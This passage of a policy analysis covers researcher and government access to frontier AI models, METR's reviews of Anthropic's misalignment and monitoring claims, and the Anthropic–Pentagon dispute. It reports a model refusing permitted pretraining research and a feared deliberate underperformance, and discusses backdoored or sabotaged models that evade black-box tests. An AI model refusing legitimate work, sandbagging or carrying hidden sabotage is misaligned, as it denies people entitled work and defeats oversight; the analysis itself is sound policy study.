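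Larger public machines are planned. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a system for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A machine that size could train a model like Grok 4 in a few months if the government reserved most of it for that project. But by then developers would be training larger models.

The sums that governments have considered are also small by the industry's standards. The NAIRR task force's $2.6 billion over six years averages $433 million a year, less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once. Anthropic spent about that annual amount every four days between July and September 2026. Public computing on this scale can support hundreds of smaller experiments but can't produce a rival to the best commercial models.

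### Paying for access to existing models

Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane foresaw this problem in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 article for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They predicted that companies would increasingly offer their best models only through an interface, so academics with plenty of chips would still lack the models they most needed to study. They therefore recommended that NAIRR provide access to existing models as well as data and compute.

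Their main argument was that using an existing model costs far less than training one. They estimated that a study of GPT-3's bias against Muslims probably needed less than $100 of computing. The government could have given each of about 19,000 American doctoral students in AI five times that amount for what it cost to train Gopher, a Google DeepMind model from 2021. Training now costs far more, which strengthens this part of the argument.

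Under the plan, NAIRR would run a platform where researchers could query, fine-tune and examine models. They could use their computing allowance on models hosted by NAIRR or by the models' developers. They would need separate approval for models that are easy to misuse, and NAIRR would monitor the platform for signs of abuse, such as mass-produced political messages.

Anderljung and colleagues expected that getting companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested paying developers and protecting their secrets with strong security. They also thought some companies would want independent researchers to confirm their safety claims. They raised the possibility of compulsion only for particularly high-stakes government models.

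NAIRR has since adopted a small part of the plan. It lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its model services, and researchers can apply for credits to use their models, as UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) explains. OpenAI also offers accounts to academics directly. But such credits usually give researchers the same access that paying customers get, and a company can stop donating them.

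The government could buy access instead. At the April price of Claude Mythos Preview, a large analysis job costs $3,750, so ten for each of NAIRR's 900 teams would cost about $34 million. That is nearly as much as the operations centre will receive in five years. Congress could afford it, but money alone would not have got those teams into Project Glasswing. A large public buyer might be able to negotiate for fine-tuning or for notice before a model is retired, but it would need a law to get anything the developer refused to sell.

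### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Researchers can retrain it, record its activations and publish what they find without asking the developer. Another team can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a commercial service that changes or closes.

The largest open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need at least 13 of them to load the model and more to use it. Public computing is therefore most valuable when combined with open weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, uses one of NAIRR's clusters to let researchers across the country study the internal computations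 of large models that they couldn't run themselves.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. They were still some months behind in December 2026. This gap hardly matters for most teaching and much research on how models work. It matters more to a mathematician who needs the strongest available model, or to a defender facing attackers who have one. These comparisons cover only released models, so open-weight models are further behind what developers' own staff can use. Safety researchers also can't assume that a finding about an open model holds for Claude or GPT.

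The best open-weight models are now Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and said removing the models later would take years, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

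The danger of Chinese models depends on how people use them. A university that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. The model could still contain a backdoor, and having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. A backdoor is a serious concern if the model writes software for a power company, but much less serious if a student is studying the model's activations on an isolated machine. A broad ban on Chinese models in federally funded work could therefore deprive researchers of some of the best models to study, with little gain in security.

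Another drawback of relying on Chinese models is that their developers could stop publishing new ones. Researchers could keep the old models, but these would soon fall behind the frontier. The United States has begun to fund an alternative. NSF and Nvidia are putting $152 million into an Ai2 project to build fully open models for science. That is less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so these models are unlikely to match the best commercial ones. But they should let researchers examine the training data and code as well as the weights, which few open-weight developers allow.

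## Whether voluntary programmes reach the people who need them

Public computers and open-weight models still fall short of the frontier, so most scientists who want the best model must use what developers sell or give away. Developers now give away a lot of access. In November 2026 OpenAI promised free accounts to as many as 200,000 academics. People who want to study the models themselves have had less success getting access, and it is hard to find out how often developers turn them down.

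### Free ChatGPT accounts for academics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite up to four colleagues from the same university, and each colleague took one of the places.

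By 10 August, twelve days after the launch, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places. It put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery among the eligible ones for the first 10,000 places.

An application's chance of success depended on team size. If all 13,000 applications were eligible and each asked for five places, the first 10,000 places would cover only 2,000 applications, or about 15 per cent. If the average team had three people, they would cover about 3,300, or 26 per cent. Any ineligible applications would have improved the odds for the rest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reported that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November. If they all came from the first wave of applications, the chances were about twice as high.

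On 16 November OpenAI doubled its overall target to 200,000 and dropped the lottery after complaints from researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* sets out several changes to the summer terms.

| | Summer pilot | November round |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 10,000 at first | 50,000 grants, for up to 150,000 people |
| Plan | Roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| Team | Applicant and up to four colleagues | Applicant and up to two colleagues |
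| Selection | Lottery | First come, first served |
| Length | One year | Up to 12 months |

Plus is the lower tier, and OpenAI has long charged $20 a month for it. Pro costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. At those prices, a year's accounts would be worth $12,000 to a five-person team in the pilot but $720 to a three-person team that joins now. The pilot included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's most advanced model, along with higher usage limits and room for longer documents. New participants can still use what OpenAI calls its frontier models, but within the limits of a Plus account. In the past, OpenAI has kept the Pro versions of its models, which use more computation on each question, for its more expensive plans.

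OpenAI says most pilot participants would have stayed within the Plus limits anyway, so the change lets the same resources serve more teams. That is a sensible way to help the typical user, but the remaining participants may have needed the programme most. OpenAI found in July that the heaviest scientific users of its tools were almost twice as likely as their peers to set tasks that would take a person four hours or more. A mathematician who needs a Pro model to work on a proof for days is more likely to struggle with the price than a biologist who wants help with a grant application and can probably afford $20 a month. The November grants do less for that mathematician than the pilot did.

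Many researchers can't apply to OpenAI's programme for academics. Its help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, limits applications to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computer science. Doctoral students can join only as collaborators. Economists and political scientists don't qualify through their own fields, even if they study how AI affects jobs or elections. People at non-profit research groups outside universities don't qualify either.

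OpenAI estimated in July that 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. The full programme of 200,000 accounts would be enough for about 15 per cent of them, though some are presumably students or company employees, who would not be eligible.

The programme treats critics fairly at the application stage, because a lottery or a queue gives OpenAI little room to favour agreeable researchers. A computer scientist who has published embarrassing findings about ChatGPT can apply on the same terms as a chemist, but if accepted gets an ordinary account. OpenAI doesn't train its models on participants' data by default, but it may study how they use ChatGPT, and publishes only aggregated results. Someone probing the model for faults may not want the company to study the tests. Axios also pointed out that the programme doesn't offer access to weights and training data,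 which is the main request from people who study AI.

### Credits from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have mostly offered academics credits, which pay for a set amount of use. Anthropic launched its AI for Science programme in May 2025, offering each project up to $20,000 in credits over six months, mainly in biology. It said it would select projects based on the applicants' scientific record, the likely impact and how much AI could speed up the work. Anthropic separately gave credits for research on AI safety. Google's cloud business has offered up to $5,000 in credits to faculty and postdoctoral researchers, and $1,000 to doctoral students.

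Google has also let selected research groups try Co-Scientist, a system built on Gemini that proposes hypotheses. R&D World reports Google's account of one trial, in which the system took two days to produce a hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. OpenAI also offers credits through its Researcher Access Program.

Credits and accounts suit different work. A researcher who wants to put the same 50,000 questions to a model needs credits, because an account is designed for a person typing. But credits can run out mid-project, and company staff usually decide which proposals deserve them. A developer may find a proposal to measure how often its model lies to users less attractive than one to find a new antibiotic, even when the first is excellent science.

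### Access for people who study the models

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen of AWO looked at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and interviewed outside researchers. They concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers, and so could favour research that fitted their own priorities or threatened their business less. Developers could suspend the accounts of people testing their models, and few had a proper appeals process. They also changed models without documenting the changes well enough for others to repeat an experiment. Leading developers shared no training data, and none of the six published anything about how people used its models.

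Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to run a researcher access scheme. Nobody has set one up for frontier models, but some of their findings are out of date. OpenAI now publishes figures it selects on how scientists use ChatGPT, and a few evaluators get much deeper access than interviewees described in 2024.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails is the clearest case of a voluntary arrangement reaching people who needed it. Apollo Research had no such exemption from the filters on AI research in Anthropic's Fable, and a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of no trusted-access programme for people those filters blocked.

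Those filters were also unpredictable. One researcher reported that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even on toy models. The researcher stopped using it for such work, partly out of fear that it would deliberately do a bad job. Another researcher had used about two million tokens on experiments with small models without any refusals. After comparing their experiences, the two suspected that text from earlier in the first researcher's conversation had triggered the filter. With so few reports, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much legitimate research the filters stopped.

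People working for a developer can face fewer obstacles. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats by its contractors over the eleven months to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Unusual versions of models seem to have been easier to get in the past. Commenters recalled that around 2023, outsiders could get GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant, by messaging someone at the company. Few people wanted it, because it was much less useful than the assistant version. OpenAI shared helpful-only versions less readily. By July 2026, one commenter thought that access to any unreleased model might need the government's approval as well as the developer's.

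Evaluators say little about what they have asked for and failed to get. In the same discussion, a METR employee who develops test methods said that METR usually describes its access when it publishes its evaluation of a model. If a developer refused something important before then, METR would complain to the company, and would tell the government if the refusal left METR unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. The employee stressed that this was partly a guess, and also wrote that METR is "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and doesn't ask for everything it could have. METR's silence about a model is therefore poor evidence that it got what it needed.

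### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When METR does publish, it can disagree with the company it reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risks from the models it had by 15 July, including Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web.

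METR examined this claim using the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had left out of the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

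That last finding is the best argument for deep access in this episode, because someone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring and no way of knowing it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and based it on the internal report alone. METR also reviewed an unredacted report in March on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic supplied "extensive" non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in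 November. This time METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR kept its access after its critical review in May, and later got more. In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed evaluators such as METR so that they could verify any commitments to pace AI development. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same internal tools and systems as its own risk team, plus company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the journalist 春夏冬 (2026), reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR's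 continued access is better evidence that critics can keep theirs than any developer's promise would be.

However, this evidence covers only one group, which critics consider too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published reviews partly answer the charge that it is too lenient with Anthropic, but they don't answer the objection about revocation, since the November review and the six desks both depended on Anthropic's continued consent.

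Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The report stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Readers still have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment", because the study of how people could lose control of AI is so new that auditors have no settled methods to apply. Two competent evaluators could read the withheld examples and disagree about how worrying they are. If Anthropic showed the same material to a second group with no ties to METR, the public would at least learn whether the two groups disagreed.

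### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a developer's staff to tell them which records matter and which tests have gone wrong. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dispute that followed involves METR.

According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

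Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has good reasons to control what leaves the company, since a careless message about an unreleased model could help a rival or a hacker. The three may also have shared something improper for an honest purpose. But the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever account is right. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An engineer who has read about the case may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, or not answer at all.

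A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could reduce that risk by naming the staff who may speak to the evaluator and the topics they may discuss. The developer could still punish staff for leaking model weights, but not for honestly answering a question the agreement covered. Under a purely voluntary system, the developer decides whether to sign such an agreement and can usually decline to renew it.

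### Why refusals are hard to count

Unusually, OpenAI disclosed how many people applied to its academic programme, which makes it possible to estimate the odds of acceptance. For deep access, outsiders mostly learn about successful requests, because those lead to published evaluations. A university group that asks for a helpful-only model and gets no reply has nothing to publish, and it may prefer not to complain if it hopes to ask again.

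This makes voluntary access look better than it is, though nobody can say by how much. It also makes voluntary access harder to compare with a legal right. The long delays under the EU's Digital Services Act are public knowledge because regulators handle researchers' requests. If a developer ignored dozens of requests for deep access to a model, there might be no public record of it. Developers could fix this with little effort by publishing how many such requests they receive and grant, how long they take to decide and why they refuse. These totals wouldn't reveal anything about how a model works.

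## What defence risks when a private supplier can refuse

A scientist who can't get the best model can usually do the same work more slowly with an older one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may not be able to wait, because an adversary may already have a model as good as the best one. They also act for an elected government responsible for the country's defence. Military use is therefore the strongest case for compelling developers to supply their models. The main test of that case so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

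### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, from March 2025. It also records that Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

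By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons choose and kill people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't shut off a model that the department had installed, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have learned of a violation.

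In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

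### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

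At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

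### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage or tamper with its systems. In 2010, Congress passed the first of the two laws Hegseth used, because it worried that a global technology industry exposed military networks to attack. The law allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of national security systems, such as those that command troops or form part of a weapon. The ban also covers subcontractors, so a firm making targeting software couldn't build Claude into it.

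The law covers less than Hegseth's announcement did. It gives him no power over other government departments, and he can't use it to stop a defence contractor from buying Claude for unrelated work. An aircraft maker could still use Claude to design a civilian airliner.

Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that Hegseth had also issued a designation under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress sent challenges under the two laws to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

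### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the president's ban and the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk, which requires an "adversary". But she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

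The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the department thought necessary and authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

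The statutes explain part of the difference. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the Pentagon didn't need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

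On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court had not yet decided whether to grant a rehearing but probably would. Until it grants one, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies and its unrelated business with defence firms.

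### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. In the parts OpenAI published, the Pentagon agrees not to let the models direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff, so it keeps some technical control that Anthropic lacked.

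OpenAI's position differs from Anthropic's less than the public quarrel suggested, but the difference matters. OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly restates existing rules, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even to lawful uses. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

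xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. According to The Information, its contract says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

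### Who should decide what is acceptable

The Pentagon's argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for an operation, but neither can remove Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A company that makes fighter jets doesn't choose the targets. Amodei accepts much of this, and wrote in his February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

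A supplier's limits can also disrupt military operations. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If a swarm of drones were approaching a ship and only an autonomous system could react quickly enough, the crew would have no time to call. Vague limits could make people too cautious. An analyst sorting intercepted foreign messages might avoid using Claude because some of the messages mention Americans, even if the contract allowed the work.

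The Pentagon also fears what a supplier might build into its next model. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off or change it in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The government still worries that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to do certain military tasks badly. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but Charnock and colleagues noted that black-box tests have a poor record of finding backdoors, so the fear has some basis. But the government conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which makes the fear a better argument for demanding deep access to every supplier's models than for excluding only Anthropic.

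Anthropic bases part of its argument on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. An engine maker can likewise refuse to certify its engine for conditions in which it has seen the engine fail. The buyer may disagree, but it can't expect the maker to vouch for that use.

Anthropic's objection on surveillance is mostly to the law. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. This did limited harm while nobody had time to read most of the records. A model could combine them into profiles of millions of people, and Amodei argued that lawmakers did not write existing law with this in mind. The executive branch is also the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes in secret legal opinions. "All lawful uses"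 can therefore mean any use the government's own lawyers approve, until a court rules otherwise.

The government is right that a company shouldn't command the armed forces, and Anthropic is right that a company needn't sell a product for every purpose its customer thinks lawful. Both principles can hold as long as the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Congress could also write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would be better than leaving them to a company's contract or a secretary's memo.

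### Whether competition solves the problem

So far, competition among suppliers has let the Pentagon replace those that refuse. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that he had many other vendors. Three days later the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested, and other contractors continued the work.

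Replacing a supplier takes time, though. Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks when the dispute began, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. A replacement also has to be good enough. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well ahead of its rivals at finding software flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, began deploying it that month. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was under orders to remove them, which strongly suggests that the substitutes were not as good.

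Competition among suppliers doesn't help a buyer if they all share the same objection. When drug companies refused to sell American states drugs for executions, some states postponed executions or turned to other methods. AI developers haven't united in this way, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and staff who are hard to replace can influence what their employers will sell.

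A buyer can reduce the danger without a mandate by keeping two suppliers on its classified networks and requiring long notice before either leaves. It can also insist on being able to keep running models it has already installed. Anthropic can't switch off an installed Claude model, so a refusal would mean the Pentagon lost access to future versions, and the loss would grow gradually as frontier models improved. There is still a case for compulsion if one company has a decisive lead, refuses to sell during a war, and has no rival that can catch up in time, but this hasn't happened yet.

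The designation may weaken competition. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without findings or a hearing. A start-up with a useful model might decide that selling to the Pentagon isn't worth that risk. Competition also gives the public little protection from misuse, because a supplier that insists on limits can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

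### The cryptography findings

Suppliers also decide whether to tell the government about discoveries it needs to know about. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), describes flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed but pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

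The companies reported the weaknesses to the government before going public and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Those talks had been going on since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

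Spy agencies have historically been ahead in this field. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published it, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Outsiders can't know whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses, but VandeHei reports that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA, which suggests at least some of that progress was new to it.

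A public warning had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers could withdraw it because it was not yet in use, whereas the December findings concern systems that people rely on today.

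On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that in a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements can be true if an attack is still too expensive for most criminals but within reach of a rich state in a few years. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027, several years early.

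The NSA reportedly wanted more than advance notice. It asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, the New York Times reported (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports and said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

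Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing legitimate research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of flaws in systems already in use, and time to repair them. But she argues that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same flaws, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is also a standard view among cryptographers.

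Research can still help an adversary if the laboratory is insecure, because a spy who stole a finished attack would save the adversary the time and computing needed to discover it. The risk of theft is a good reason to strengthen security and limit how many people know the details, but a weaker reason to stop the work, because defenders would then learn later which systems they need to replace.

The episode supports a legal duty to report such discoveries more than a duty to supply models. The government learned of these findings because the companies told it, and it couldn't have demanded findings it didn't know existed. Another developer might keep quiet to avoid being asked to stop, or delay reporting until after a share sale. A short reporting rule would cover that case and leave the companies free to choose their customers.

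### What defence has lost so far

The government has not shown that Anthropic's limits stopped any military operation. Michael cited one incident, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude during an operation. He identified no step the company took to prevent that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. Classified failures could exist, but the government had good reason to outline one for the court. When Lin ruled in August, her earlier order had kept the first designation suspended for five months, and the government had not shown that the suspension harmed national security.

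The clearest case of Claude refusing government work involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Most of the documented disruption came from the government's own orders. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off Claude within days of the president's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Contractors had to find out where they had used Claude and whether they could replace it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.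 The court record doesn't include an estimate of what any of this cost the government.

Anthropic's losses are also mostly forecasts. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures after four weeks, and the company later held the largest initial public offering on record in November.

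The Pentagon may be losing more now, since the September ruling lets it continue removing Claude. If Claude is better than its replacements at some task, such as finding flaws in weapons software, the department will do that task less well. Nobody has published a comparison of the models on classified work, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss is. The Pentagon could measure it by giving Claude and its replacements the same tasks before it finishes removing Claude.

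## Whether government control widens access or narrows it

In 2026 the US government's interventions mostly narrowed access to AI models, though the broadest restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the military's own use of Claude, but in June the government also stopped other people from using two of the company's newest models. Supporters of public control often expect officials to give access to people whom companies neglect, such as small hospitals or university critics.

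Part of the confusion comes from the word "access", which covers three separate powers. A government can inspect a model to see whether it is dangerous, use the model for its own work, or decide who else may use it. An agency that asks for access to an unreleased model might want any of these. Inspection changes little for other users unless it delays a release. Only the third power can open a model to thousands of hospitals and laboratories, though it can also be used to shut them out.

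### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, covers all three powers but depends on developers' consent (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials and the developer then choose the trusted partners together.

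The 30 days come before the release to partners, so if the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, everyone else would wait two months.

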